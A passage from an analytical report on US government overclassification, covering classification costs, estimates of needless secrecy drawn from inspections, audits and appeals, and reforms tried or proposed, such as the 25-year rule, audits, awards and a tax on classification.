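| Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | 36% |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | 30% |
| Physical security | $2.63 billion | 14% |
| Personnel security | $2.14 billion | 12% |
| Education and training | $836 million | 5% |
| Classification management | $388 million | 2% |
| Declassification | $103 million | 0.6% |
| Other | $264 million | 1% |

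The government spent about $179 on the whole system for every dollar it spent on declassification. If the entire declassification budget had gone to the 83.8 million pages agencies reviewed, it would have come to about $1.22 a page. ISOO found that declassification's share of spending was falling every year and warned that this would cost more in the long run, because agencies have to keep guarding the records they do not release.

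Much of the $18.39 billion protects information that ought to be secret, so the total doesn't measure the cost of overclassification. Agencies would need guards and secure networks even if they never marked a document needlessly. Dividing the total by 49.4 million derivative decisions gives about $372 each, but removing one needless marking would save far less, because most of the spending would continue. The saving would be larger if an agency released enough records to close a vault or shut down a network.

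The estimates are also hard to check. A guard at a naval base protects the cars in the parking lot as well as the classified files, so one agency might count his whole salary as a cost of secrecy and another only half. ISOO reported that agencies had trouble separating such costs and that it could not audit or reconstruct their figures. About $1.2 billion of the 2017 increase was in the broad category of management, oversight and planning, and could reflect either new spending or existing spending that agencies categorized differently.

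The number of security clearance investigations that agencies reported to ISOO changed enormously from year to year, even though investigations should be easier to count because each one is a separate piece of work.

| Fiscal year | Reported spending on clearance investigations | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion | |
| 2022 | about $714 million | down 52% |
| 2023 | about $300 million | down 58% |
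| 2024 | about $983 million | up 228% |

Reported spending on investigations fell by $1.2 billion, or 80%, between 2021 and 2023. That drop is nearly twelve times what the government spent on declassification in 2017. ISOO could not tell whether the falls in 2022 and 2023 were real or came from different accounting methods. If they were real, agencies should have carried out far fewer investigations or paid much less for each one, so comparing the reported costs with the number of investigations would be a simple test. If agencies cannot report even this cost consistently, their estimates for shared guards and computer networks deserve less trust.

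### A cost in nobody's budget

As the earlier model assumed, the division head in the radar example pays nothing from her own budget when she marks the night-watch roster Secret, so she has no financial reason to hesitate.

Her superiors have little reason to object either, because they get no credit for reducing costs they cannot see. In its report for fiscal 2017, the Information Security Oversight Office recommended that agencies include estimates of classification costs in their budget requests, and that the White House budget office consider making classification a separate budget line. Until those changes were made, it expected agencies to have trouble estimating the costs and getting money for the work.

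A separate budget line would help Congress compare agencies but do less to change the division head's decision. If the Navy reported a single total of several billion dollars, one roster would not visibly change it. She would need to see a cost that rose with her own office's classified work, such as a charge for storage or for each new user of a classified network. Proposals to tax agencies' classification budgets also have a weakness, because an agency could lower its tax by changing how it sorts its costs.

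ISOO thought cost might already have restrained some officials, and considered it the likely reason original classifiers chose shorter classification periods in fiscal 2017. But most of the saving from a shorter period comes after the tenth year, when the official may have changed jobs, and it goes to whichever office stores the records. Cost therefore gives an individual official little reason to choose an earlier declassification date, though it may explain the change if agency leaders ordered it.

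### More caution or more email

Derivative decisions rose about fifteenfold between fiscal 1997 and their peak of 95.2 million in fiscal 2012. Officials may have become more cautious, or they may just have written more. An officer who arranged a meeting by telephone in 1997 might later have used email on a classified network, where each reply could count as another decision. The volume may still be rising. In November 2026, Federal News Network reported that the Defense Department wanted its new system to help manage a "growing volume of classified material".

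To separate the two explanations, ISOO would need to know how many documents officials write in total. Suppose an office wrote 1,000 documents in 1997 and classified 200 of them, then wrote 15,000 in 2012. If it classified 3,000 of those, the share would still be 20%, and the extra writing would explain all the growth. If it classified 6,000, the share would have doubled to 40%, and something besides volume would account for half of the 2012 total. Agencies did not give ISOO good enough data on total volume. In its 2017 report, ISOO concluded that nobody could judge whether the amount of derivative classification was justified without more accurate figures for the volume and growth of information.

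A rising share could mean that officials had become more cautious or that the office had taken on more sensitive work. To tell which, reviewers would also need to check random samples from each year against the same standard and see whether needless markings had become more common. Counting emails and finished reports separately would help too. If email were the main cause of the growth, most of it should be in emails, whereas greater caution should also increase the share of finished reports that officials classify.

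The existing figures are only weak evidence of why the number of classification decisions changed. Between fiscal 1997 and 2004, both original and derivative decisions more than doubled. More email cannot easily explain the rise in original decisions, since forwarding a message does not create a new secret. New military and intelligence work after the September 11 attacks could explain it, as could greater caution. From 2004 to 2012, original decisions fell by 79% while derivative decisions rose sixfold. That pattern fits more email and wider use of classification guides better than a growing desire to make new facts secret.

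Derivative decisions then fell by 48% between 2012 and 2017. Changes in how agencies counted them are a more plausible cause than a drop in email use or caution. Officials are unlikely to have halved their use of email, and no known reform was large enough to halve their caution.

Even if email explains all the earlier growth, overclassification could still have become a larger problem. An official who needlessly classifies one document in ten leaves 100 needless markings for reviewers to eventually remove if she writes 1,000 documents, and 1,500 if she writes 15,000.

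## How much is overclassified: inspections, appeals and estimates

Nobody has measured what share of classification is needless. Published figures range from under 1% to 90%, partly because some cover new documents and others cover papers from the 1950s. They also differ in what they count as needless, which can mean a marking that breaks the rules or a secret that the speaker thinks is not worth keeping.

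Estimates of overclassification also depend on whether inspectors count documents or paragraphs. Suppose a Navy report has ten paragraphs marked Secret and only six of them need protection. An inspector who asks whether the report should be classified finds no error, but one who checks each Secret paragraph finds that 40% are overclassified.

### Where the figures of 50% to 90% come from

The 50% figure comes from a House hearing in August 2004. Representative Christopher Shays, the subcommittee's chairman, asked each witness whether overclassification was closer to a 10% problem or a 90% problem. Carol Haave, the Pentagon official in charge of counterintelligence and security, first said she didn't know. Shays told her she knew more than most people, and after he pressed her further she said, "How about if I say 50-50?"

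Within a day, Secrecy News ran the remark under the headline *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004). The Washington Times (2004) reported it as "at least half" of what the government classifies each year. The following March, the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that collects declassified records, testified to Congress that Haave had "confessed" that 50% of the Pentagon's information was overclassified.

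J. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, said at the same hearing that he thought over half of classified information might meet the criteria for classification and still not be worth classifying, because secrecy did more harm than good. He gave no percentage for information that was classified against the rules. Under the definition that ISOO later gave inspectors general, information that meets the criteria is not overclassified, so his figure does not measure overclassification in that sense.

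William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, estimated that officials were initially right to classify about 80% of information on intelligence sources and methods, but that much of it stayed secret after the source or method was gone. He thought they heavily overclassified analysts' conclusions. His answer suggests that a single percentage for the whole government would hide large differences by subject and by the age of the information.

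The 75% figure comes from Thomas Kean, the chairman of the 9/11 Commission, who told a reporter in July 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* (2016) used this as a rate for "very current" information. But Kean had read about one subject, almost three years after the attacks, when some of the secrets had probably lost their value.

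The 90% figure has two main sources. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a new classification system under which about 90% of classified information would no longer qualify. That reflects how strict the proposal was, not how often officials broke the existing rules. The other source is Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, who estimated that only 10% of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". The Moynihan Commission took his remark from a 1991 collection of seminar talks, *Issues of Command and Control*. The McDaniel talk excerpted there dates from 1987 and is about how the White House handles information in a crisis.

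Blanton told Congress that the commission gave McDaniel's estimate far more credence than the 5% to 10% it had heard from insiders. But the commission's chapter lists the high and low estimates together, without giving McDaniel's more credence, and concludes that attempts at precision "may be futile". The higher figure has lasted anyway, and *Even The National Intelligence Director Admits Government Secrecy Is A Problem* (Harper, 2024) still put overclassification at up to 90%.

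Kean, Leonard and McDaniel had all handled many secrets, so their impressions are a good reason to doubt that overclassification is a trivial problem. But none of these estimates rests on a known sample, and people who read classified documents are more likely to remember absurd markings than sensible ones.

### What inspectors found in current documents

ISOO's own estimates were much lower. For over a decade before 1997, it put the share of documents classified unnecessarily at 1% to 10%, according to the Moynihan Commission. The largest review behind this estimate, in 1992, covered nearly 11,000 documents. Inspectors concluded that 1.5% should not have been classified and that the need to classify another 1.7% was questionable.

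These results probably understate the problem, because ISOO counted whole documents, and one valid secret is enough to justify classifying a document. The later estimates were also based on less evidence. In May 1996 ISOO's director, Steven Garfinkel, told the commission's staff that the rate was 5% to 10% "at most", but his office had not reviewed agencies' classified documents on site since 1994.

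Recent inspections mostly report marking errors, which are easy to mistake for overclassification. In fiscal 2024, ISOO found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 documents it reviewed. If the analyst in the radar example had forgotten to cite the Navy guide on his budget memo, the memo would have counted as one of these documents even though the radar's range was properly Secret. A few marking errors do cause overclassification, such as setting the declassification date too late.

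ISOO did not publish a separate rate of overclassification. A rate from that year would not have represented the whole government anyway, because four of the five agencies inspected mainly used other agencies' secrets, whereas the Defense Department and the CIA accounted for over 80% of classification in the 1990s.

A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, most clearly shows the difference between marking errors and overclassification. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) covered 111 classified documents from five offices under the secretary of defense. Auditors found marking errors in 92 of them, or 83%, but questioned the decision to classify in only 26%, according to Nextgov's *GAO criticizes DOD classification program* (2006). Using marking errors to measure overclassification would have more than tripled the rate.

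Even the 26%, or 29 documents, includes problems other than overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists quotes GAO's two main concerns. One was whether everything marked as classified met the criteria, and anything that didn't was overclassified. The other was that officials had treated similar information differently within the same document, and in those cases the mistake might have been leaving a passage unclassified. The sample was also small. Even if the 111 documents had been chosen at random from the whole department, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 34%. They came from five offices close to the secretary, which may not resemble an air base or a shipyard.

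By contrast, the Energy Department's own inspectors reviewed 12,000 documents between 2000 and 2005 and found only 20 misclassified, or about 0.2%, according to the Center for Effective Government. The department had detailed classification guides and frequent inspections, so its staff may really have made fewer mistakes. But GAO found that at some sites the inspectors saw only documents from collections that local officials had selected.

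The legal standard also differed. In the 1990s, 80% to 90% of the Energy Department's classification decisions came under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to show that releasing it would do damage. An inspector can therefore find that a marking follows the law without asking whether the information is dangerous.

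Inspectors general have added little to these figures. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in a 1995 white paper that the department's process was "fundamentally sound" and that needless classification did not explain how much classified material it held. Congress later ordered new reviews through the Reducing Over-Classification Act, but the inspector general looked mainly at procedure, and critics complained about this at the time.

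### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

The best-documented sample consists of old records that agencies had withdrawn from public access. Starting in 1999, agencies reexamined files already open to researchers at the National Archives and its presidential libraries, and had at least 25,315 records removed. The CIA and the Air Force worked partly under classified agreements with the Archives. Everyone involved later accepted that those agreements should never have been classified.

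Matthew Aid, a historian, complained to the National Archives in December 2005 and then supplied 15 examples. After the program to withdraw records from public access became public, the Archivist of the United States, Allen Weinstein, suspended it until the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) could investigate, according to the History News Network. ISOO reported its results in *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006).

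Auditors sampled 1,353 records and called a withdrawal appropriate if any part of the record clearly still qualified for secrecy. They called it inappropriate if no part did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the rules.

| Who reexamined the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
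| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, files a researcher had copied and put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All sampled groups | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The 24% depends heavily on which records the auditors sampled. They counted all 134 of the emergency agency's withdrawals as inappropriate because the rules then banned reclassifying properly released records, even though some of the information might have met classification standards. Those records made up 10% of the sample but about 42% of the inappropriate withdrawals. The Air Force had removed 80% of the records in these groups but supplied only 30% of the sample. Weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn lowers the inappropriate share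 to about 12% and raises the questionable share to about 17%.

Other features of the audit make the problem look smaller than it was. A record passed if a single item in it deserved protection. Many of the CIA's withdrawals passed only because an otherwise unclassified paper listed a CIA official as a recipient. The CIA also withdrew some records it knew were entirely unclassified, to hide which ones contained the secrets it wanted to protect.

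Official judgments about classification can differ widely. The auditors found almost nothing wrong with the Kennedy Library's withdrawals of records. But when the library referred 612 of its records to other agencies, the agencies decided 269 cases and found 156 of the records unclassified or suitable for release in full. The auditors may have sampled mostly other records, or the agencies may have been willing to release information that the auditors thought still qualified for protection.

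The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification throughout the government. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Director's Message* (2006), Leonard likewise wrote that the results reflected challenges facing the whole system. The audit is good evidence that agencies made many bad decisions when they had time to look closely at a record. It can't show how often new documents are overclassified, because the records it covered were not typical of them. They were decades old, which makes needless secrecy more likely, but agencies had picked them out as sensitive, which makes it less likely.

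### What appeals show

Rates of overclassification are much higher in appeals than in inspections of current documents. In fiscal 2024, ISCAP ruled on 33 documents that agencies had withheld in whole or in part.

| ISCAP's decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 (61%) | 140 (32%) |
| Released in part | 6 (18%) | 258 (59%) |
| Agency's decision upheld | 7 (21%) | 38 (9%) |

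In 79% of the documents, therefore, the panel released more than the agency had. Earlier figures are similar. In 2004 Leonard said the panel overrode agencies in 60-odd percent of cases, and in 2016 Blanton put the share at more than 70%. Agencies also find releasable material when someone asks them directly. Lin cites a calculation by Goitein and Shapiro that agencies released at least part of the requested records in 92% of cases.

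These figures show that agencies often withhold more than they need to, even when they review a document a second time. ISCAP's members come mostly from national security departments, so they are unlikely to be careless about secrets. But the rates do not apply to classified documents in general, because requesters choose what to appeal. Suppose 10% of the 10,000 documents in an archive are needlessly secret. If researchers are good at spotting them, they might appeal 100 documents, 79 of which are needlessly secret. The panel would then overrule the agency 79% of the time, although only 10% of the archive was needlessly secret.

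Agencies' earlier decisions can bias the rate in the other direction. If an agency releases the easy documents when someone first requests them, only the harder ones reach the panel, which then sides with the agency more often.

A document's age also matters, because the panel decides whether it needs protection now. When the panel released papers from 1961 on US involvement in Laos, it did not rule that officials had been wrong to classify them at the time. A partial release may free one paragraph or nearly the whole document, so the 258 pages in that group could still contain a great deal of secret text.

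The fiscal 2024 sample is also smaller than it looks. Its 33 documents came from 14 appeals, and 18 of the documents came from a single appeal over military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. If the panel treated those 18 alike, one judgment decided more than half of the results.

### Documents reviewed twice and studies of cables

Sometimes the government reviews two copies of the same document and blacks out different parts. In November 2016 the Pentagon's Joint Staff withheld parts of a 1986 paper on strategy toward the Soviet Union. Blanton's colleagues found that another Pentagon office had released the whole paper six years earlier. Neither the defense secretary's office nor the National Security Council had objected to releasing all of it.

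In another case, an experienced reviewer went over two copies of the same White House email, a little over a week apart. The email was to Colin Powell, then the deputy national security adviser. The reviewer blacked out the middle of the first copy and the top and bottom of the second, calling the hidden text Secret each time, so the two copies together revealed the whole email. He later explained that different stories had been in the news each time.

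When two reviewers disagree about the same passage under the same rules, at least one is wrong. The Joint Staff case is especially hard to defend, since information rarely becomes more sensitive between its 24th and 30th years. But the National Security Archive publishes these pairs of reviews because they conflict, and nobody has counted the pairs that match. The cases show that reviewers can be inconsistent, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

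Computers can look for inconsistency across far more documents. Souza, Connelly and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They trained algorithms to predict whether officials had classified a cable from features such as its subject and wording. The algorithms could identify 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the unclassified ones. The researchers found many examples of both overclassification and underclassification among the errors.

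That error rate does not measure how much is overclassified. If an algorithm predicts that a Secret cable should be unclassified, the official may have been wrong, or the algorithm may have missed the importance of one name. If officials consistently overclassified a whole subject, the algorithm would learn to do the same, and those cables would not count as errors. A collection of released cables also lacks the full text of cables the government still withholds.

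The State Department's later model has the same limitation, because its high rate of agreement with human reviewers measures only how predictable they were.

### The likely range and how to narrow it

Inspections suggest that roughly 2% to 25% of newly classified documents should not have been classified at all. ISOO's large 1992 review found a rate near the bottom of that range, and GAO's small 2006 review found one near the top. At those rates, between 1 million and 12 million of the 49 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2017 would have been needless.

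Neither end of the range is a firm limit, because ISOO could overlook needlessly classified paragraphs inside properly classified documents, and GAO raised questions without settling them. The range also leaves out documents classified at too high a level or for too long. A rate of 50% or more is plausible for some old files, but none of the inspections of current documents found a rate close to that.

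Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a reform has worked, though the Moynihan Commission doubted that a precise figure would help explain the causes of overclassification or find remedies. After the 2006 audit, Leonard asked agency heads to routinely sample their current classified documents and check whether the classification was valid. A government-wide version could use a random sample and several reviewers who did not know the original markings.

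Suppose ISOO drew 2,000 documents at random from the main agencies, with emails and finished reports counted separately. Staff would remove the markings and mix in some unclassified documents on similar subjects, so that reviewers could not assume everything was secret. Three reviewers would then read each document independently: one from the agency that wrote it, one from another agency and one from the National Archives. For each paragraph, they would decide whether it needed protection, at what level and for how long, and describe the damage its release could do.

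The reviewers would judge each paragraph first against the damage standard in the executive order and then against the agency's guide, to separate two causes of overclassification. In the radar example, the price of the display screens would fail both tests, because its release would do no harm and no guide lists it. If the guide listed all maintenance information as Secret, a harmless maintenance schedule would fail only the first test, and the remedy would be to change the guide.

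If the true rate were 10%, a random sample of 2,000 would usually give an estimate within about 1.3 percentage points of it, provided the reviewers judged correctly. How often they disagreed would indicate how reliable their judgments were. If two reviewers disagreed on 20% of paragraphs, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates would average at least 10%.

The reviewers would also have less reason to be cautious than officials usually have, because no document would be released because of their answers. At half an hour per document, the reading would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Agencies' self-inspections already take the equivalent of 649 full-time employees a year.

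## Reforms tried and proposed, and what they changed

Official inquiries have complained about overclassification for 70 years. In 1956 the Coolidge Committee found that the Defense Department overclassified information. According to Relyea's *Managing Secrecy* (1998), another Pentagon commission, led by the retired general Richard Stilwell, reported in 1985 that officials appeared to classify too much information, and much of it at too high a level. The Moynihan Commission in 1997 and the 9/11 Commission in 2004 reached similar conclusions. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) called the government's practices "outmoded, unsustainable", in a report that Lin quotes.

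Presidents have greatly reduced the number of officials who can create new secrets, and agencies have opened hundreds of millions of old pages, even though five inquiries have reached much the same finding. The reforms that contributed most to these changes took a decision away from officials or changed what happens when nobody decides. Reforms that would change what officials themselves gain or lose have mostly not been put into practice.

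### Deadlines and limits on who can classify

Presidents usually reform classification by replacing an earlier president's order. Relyea writes that successive orders between 1953 and 1978 narrowed the grounds for secrecy and gave officials less discretion. President Reagan reversed the trend in 1982. He widened the categories of information that officials could classify, told them to lean toward classification and ended automatic declassification. Reforms made by order are easy to undo because the next president can cancel them by signing a new order.

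President Clinton began a review of the classification rules in 1993, after the Cold War ended. His task force sent the White House a draft order within seven months, but intelligence and defense officials reportedly opposed it strongly. In late 1994, Clinton issued a separate order declassifying selected old records at the National Archives. He approved a compromise version of the main order in April 1995, after months of dispute over which agency should oversee the system.

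The 1995 order introduced the 25-year rule, which made release the default for old records that nobody reviews. Suppose the Navy has a million pages about to turn 25 and enough staff to review 600,000. The other 400,000 would once have stayed secret indefinitely, but under the rule they become public unless the Navy claims an exemption. The Navy now has to spend money to keep old records secret, so it has a reason to release unimportant ones.

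Aftergood put the early results at about 400 million pages declassified in two years of the late 1990s, or roughly 200 million a year, more than four times the rate in fiscal 2017. The government also began to spend more on declassification. The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, could identify only $6 million of such spending in 1992, while agencies reported $103 million for 2017. The figures come from different accounting methods and are not adjusted for inflation, but those problems are unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference.

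The deadline was only partly responsible for the releases. The end of the Cold War had made many secrets less dangerous, and historians and advocacy groups were pressing for access. Agencies won exemptions that let them keep some records classified for 50 or 75 years. The rule forces agencies to decide whether to declassify a record, but the reviewers who decide have little to gain from releasing it.

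Limits on who can classify have also worked. Almost 60,000 people held original classification authority in the early 1970s, compared with 1,661 in fiscal 2024. Someone without that authority cannot create a new secret, so this kind of reform does not depend on officials' courage or goodwill. But it does not restrict derivative classifiers, who make nearly all classification decisions.

Some agencies have also reconsidered which facts should be secret. Lin cites a 1995 review in which the Energy Department declassified the complete list of US nuclear explosive tests and some of its history of producing material for nuclear weapons. Declassifying a fact can affect many documents, because every later writer can use it freely.

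The government-wide review of classification guides in 2012 had a less certain effect. Original classification decisions fell from 73,477 in fiscal 2012 to 58,974 in 2013, a 20% drop that ISOO partly attributed to the review. Derivative decisions fell by 16%. These counts can fall because officials become more restrained, because agencies classify the same facts through guides instead, or because agencies count differently.

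The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has gone further than most agencies. It merged its classification guides into one and put the result on a searchable internal website, which it described to the Public Interest Declassification Board in May 2025. Employees can look up a fact's classification there more quickly than they could by finding the right paper guide, so they have less reason to copy an old marking.

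### Laws that passed and bills that did not

A House committee first recommended a general classification law in 1973. Members of Congress introduced several bills the next year, and another House committee returned to the idea in 1994. The most serious attempt was the Government Secrecy Act, which the four members of Congress on the Moynihan Commission introduced in May 1997. In March 1998 the Senate's majority and minority leaders announced that they would cosponsor it.

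The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs rewrote the bill in June 1998 and recommended that the full Senate pass it, but it did not become law.

- Officials could classify information only if the expected harm to national security outweighed the public interest in disclosure.
- They would have to justify both original and derivative decisions in writing.
- Most secrets would come up for review after ten years. Agencies could then extend them for 15 years, and after that only in "extraordinary circumstances".
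- ISOO would move from the National Archives to the Executive Office of the President, with a new name and stronger oversight powers.

The requirement for written reasons would have affected the official's choice most directly, because it would have made classifying information slower. At two minutes each, writing reasons for the 6.4 million derivative decisions of fiscal 1997 would have taken about 107 full-time employees, and for the 49.4 million decisions of 2017, more than 800. The extra work might have discouraged needless markings, but agencies would probably have responded with standard phrases that staff could paste in.

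The rewritten bill also barred courts from reviewing agencies' classification decisions, so an official who ignored the public interest would have faced questions from ISOO and a new review board, but not from a judge. Relyea also objected that the original bill defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which left officials wide discretion, and that it let the president put a new declassification center in an agency that itself classified heavily. Some people doubted that Congress could regulate classification without intruding on the president's powers, but supporters pointed out that Congress already regulated nuclear secrets.

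The bill was awaiting a vote in the full Senate in July 1998 but never became law. Congress has since passed narrower laws, including one in 2000 that created the Public Interest Declassification Board, which can recommend releases but cannot order them. The board spent years pressing for the release of 9/11 Commission records, some of which became public only in September 2026. But it gives officials no reason to change how they mark routine memos.

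The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to study overclassification. Their reviews could have raised the chance of detecting it, but the Defense Department's inspector general looked mainly at procedure. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 let members of the Public Interest Declassification Board serve for up to a year after their terms expire and let the board hire up to 12 staff if it had the money. In May 2026 the board was still asking for stable, dedicated funding.

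The bipartisan Classification Reform for Transparency Act of 2024 addressed the vagueness of the rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to build on it by having a task force, led by ISOO, strictly define "damage to the national security". As of September 2026, this was still a proposal. A clearer definition would help officials who classify because they are confused, and would make bad markings easier to challenge. It would help less with an official who knows that a fact is probably harmless but fears being blamed if she is wrong.

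### Audits, protection and awards

The Brennan Center's 2011 proposals address the official's incentives more directly. Goitein and Shapiro wanted classifiers to record their reasons and auditors to check samples of their decisions. Officials and agencies that broke the rules would face consequences. Derivative classifiers would not be punished for departing from an original decision that nobody had explained clearly. In the radar example, the briefing's author could then have removed the Secret marking from the price of the display screens with less fear of punishment.

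Spot audits work better when they check people instead of isolated documents. If an official needlessly classifies 10% of her documents and an auditor reads 20 of her documents at random, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one needless marking. If the official needlessly classified only 2%, the chance would fall to 33%. She can't predict which documents the auditor will read, so she has a reason to be more careful with all of them.

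Such checks on original classifiers would need few staff. An auditor who spent half an hour on each of the 58,501 original decisions made in fiscal 2017 would need about 29,000 hours, or roughly 15 full-time employees' work for a year. Checking every derivative decision would be impossible, but agencies could sample the work of the people who classify most. Auditors would still find it hard to prove that a marking was wrong.

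In 2012, the PIDB proposed protecting officials who manage risks carefully and decide in good faith to classify information at a lower level or not at all. Audits give officials more to lose from needless secrecy, while this protection reduces the blame they face for a harmful release. The table applies both changes to the earlier model, in which the public would want information classified when the chance of harm exceeds about 33%. The sizes of the changes are invented.

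| Reform | Official's cost of needless secrecy | Official's blame for a harmful release | Classify if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Good-faith protection | 1 | 20 | about 5% |
| Audits with penalties | 10 | 100 | about 9% |
| Both | 10 | 20 | about 33% |

Either reform alone, though a large change, leaves the official far more cautious than the public would like, but the two together close the gap. This is a reason to try them together, and not to conclude that incentives don't matter if a trial of only one is disappointing.

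Officials would be hard to convince that good-faith protection would work. The president can promise not to discipline an official who followed the rules, but cannot stop a newspaper from naming her or a supervisor from quietly passing her over for promotion. She might believe the promise only after seeing a colleague go unpunished for a release that caused harm. Protection could also make some officials careless with real secrets, so it should depend on a record of how they weighed the risk.

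Other proposals would reward employees for finding classification mistakes. Goitein and Shapiro suggested small financial rewards for employees who challenge classification decisions, and the Knight institute proposed awards for those who succeed. The direct cost would be small. Employees brought 722 formal challenges in fiscal 2010, and about 16% succeeded at least in part. An award of $1,000 for each success would have cost about $116,000.

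If awards made challenges a hundred times as common and the success rate stayed the same, agencies would have to rule on 72,200 challenges a year and pay out about $11.6 million. Some employees would look for easy wins, such as a wrongly marked email of little interest to anyone. Agencies could limit this by paying more for a correction to a classification guide than for a correction to a single document. Awards would compensate employees for the trouble of making a challenge, though they would still risk annoying colleagues.

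The Knight Institute also proposes financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. Leaders, unlike most classifiers, can change classification guides, training and staffing. But the penalties would require a reliable measure of each agency's overclassification rate, and none exists. If the government relied on agencies' own inspections, leaders would have a reason to make sure inspectors found little overclassification.

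### Charging for secrecy

Herbert Lin's 2014 scheme would put a price on classified words. It has five steps.

1. Software counts the words in the paragraphs marked at each classification level. It counts every word in a classified paragraph, even if only one fact there is secret.
2. The software multiplies each count by a price that rises with the level. Lin's example has 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words. At 5 points for a Secret word and 50 for a Top Secret word, the document scores 450 × 5 + 200 × 50 = 12,250 points.
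3. The agency sets the prices in dollars. Lin divided the system's reported annual cost, $11.6 billion, by 80.2 million classification decisions, which gives about $145 per decision. He assumed that a decision covers about 40 words, so a Secret word costs about $3.60. A Top Secret word costs $36. The example document would therefore cost $8,820.
4. Each office receives a fixed annual budget for classified writing. Staff register their documents and can see on a screen how much the office has spent.
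5. An office that spends less than its budget can use some or all of the remainder for other work. One that spends more must take the money from another part of its budget.

In the radar example, one paragraph of the budget memo contains both the secret detection range and the harmless price of the display screens. Under Lin's scheme, the analyst's office would pay less if he put the price in a separate, unclassified paragraph. Later writers could then copy the price without the Secret marking.

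Lin also describes a version without money, in which an office must declassify old documents before it can classify new ones. At an exchange ratio of ten, a new document worth 10,000 points would require the release of old ones worth 100,000. The office would earn fewer points for documents close to their release date. For example, a 2,000-point report with five years left of a 25-year term would earn it a fifth of the points, or 400. That would be enough for a new document of 40 points, equivalent to eight words classified Secret. But an office often needs other agencies' consent to declassify old records, so even a willing office might be unable to earn points.

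One reviewer of Lin's paper objected that analysts would leave out useful details to save money. Lin agreed that this could sometimes happen, but replied that busy readers prefer short memos and that people can share unclassified information more freely. The basic version would not count documents that agencies declassify within weeks or months, such as orders for a brief operation. Lin expected writers to try to lower their scores and welcomed this if they did it by using fewer classified words. Combining several paragraphs into one would not help, because the charge depends on the number of words.

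The prices are a weaker part of the plan. A decision often covers a whole document or email. If the average decision covered 400 words instead of 40, a Secret word would cost 36 cents. Lin suggests that 1% to 2% of a program's budget might go to classification. At his prices, an office with $10 million a year and a 1.5% allowance could produce only 17 documents a year like the one in his example. With prices a tenth as high, it could produce 170. Lin says the exact prices are a policy choice, like the size of a fine, and recommends a small trial before wide adoption.

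The charge falls on necessary secrets as well as needless ones, but an official who sees a high chance of harm would still rather pay it than risk the blame. In the earlier model, a charge of 10 on every marking would raise her threshold for classifying from 1% to about 11%. Unlike a penalty, the charge does not depend on an inspector finding the document and proving that the marking was wrong.

That pressure would affect the official only if she cared about her office's budget. Congress could weaken it further by taking back unspent funds. Lin also expected the executive branch to resist any scheme that made classification harder. His plan most directly addresses the problem that classifying costs the classifier nothing, but it remains a proposal.

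The better-known proposal is a classification tax, under which each agency would put an amount equal to 10% of its classification spending into its declassification program. Bill Burr and Nate Jones of the National Security Archive suggested a tax of this kind in 2011, and the Knight First Amendment Institute now wants Congress to require one. Agencies reported spending $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, so the tax would have raised about $1.84 billion, nearly 18 times what they spent on declassification that year.

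The levy would barely discourage classification, though it is often called a tax. An agency that cut its secrecy costs by $1,000 would reduce its levy by only $100, and the official classifying a document would notice neither amount. The agency would also keep the money, which would pay for its own reviewers. The main benefit would be a much larger staff to review old records, which would shorten the queues. But each reviewer would still have the same reasons to withhold a page they were unsure about.

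### Central authority over old records

President Obama's 2009 order created the National Declassification Center, much as the Moynihan Commission had proposed. The government now had an office whose main job was declassification, but the agencies still decided what to release.

The Knight Institute would give that power to the center and to the Archivist of the United States for records in the Archives' custody that are at least 25 years old, and would double the Archives' budget. In the earlier illustration, five agencies that each clear 80% of records would together clear only 33%. A single office that was just as cautious would clear 80% if it decided alone, so the change could more than double the number of records released.

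Archivists may not recognize a sentence that could identify a CIA source, but agencies could give them written guidance and keep a say over a few narrow subjects, such as living sources. Archivists can also be too cautious, as the Kennedy Library was with some of the records it withdrew. A central office would have more reason than the CIA to release old records, but its staff would still fear being blamed for releasing a harmful one.

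In 2020 the PIDB proposed that the director of national intelligence coordinate the use of new technology, including AI, for classifying and declassifying information across the government. Shared systems could save agencies from reviewing the same record separately and make conflicting decisions easier to spot. But the director also oversees agencies with some of the strongest reasons to keep secrets. Six years later the board still listed a modern, centralized system for managing classified records among its plans for the coming year.

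### Orders from the top

The White House can make many of these changes by order. In June 2022 the National Security Council's staff began a review to overhaul the rules for classified information and for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The review continued through 2024. ISOO reported that the review identified some important improvements but "did not result in the publication of new policies".

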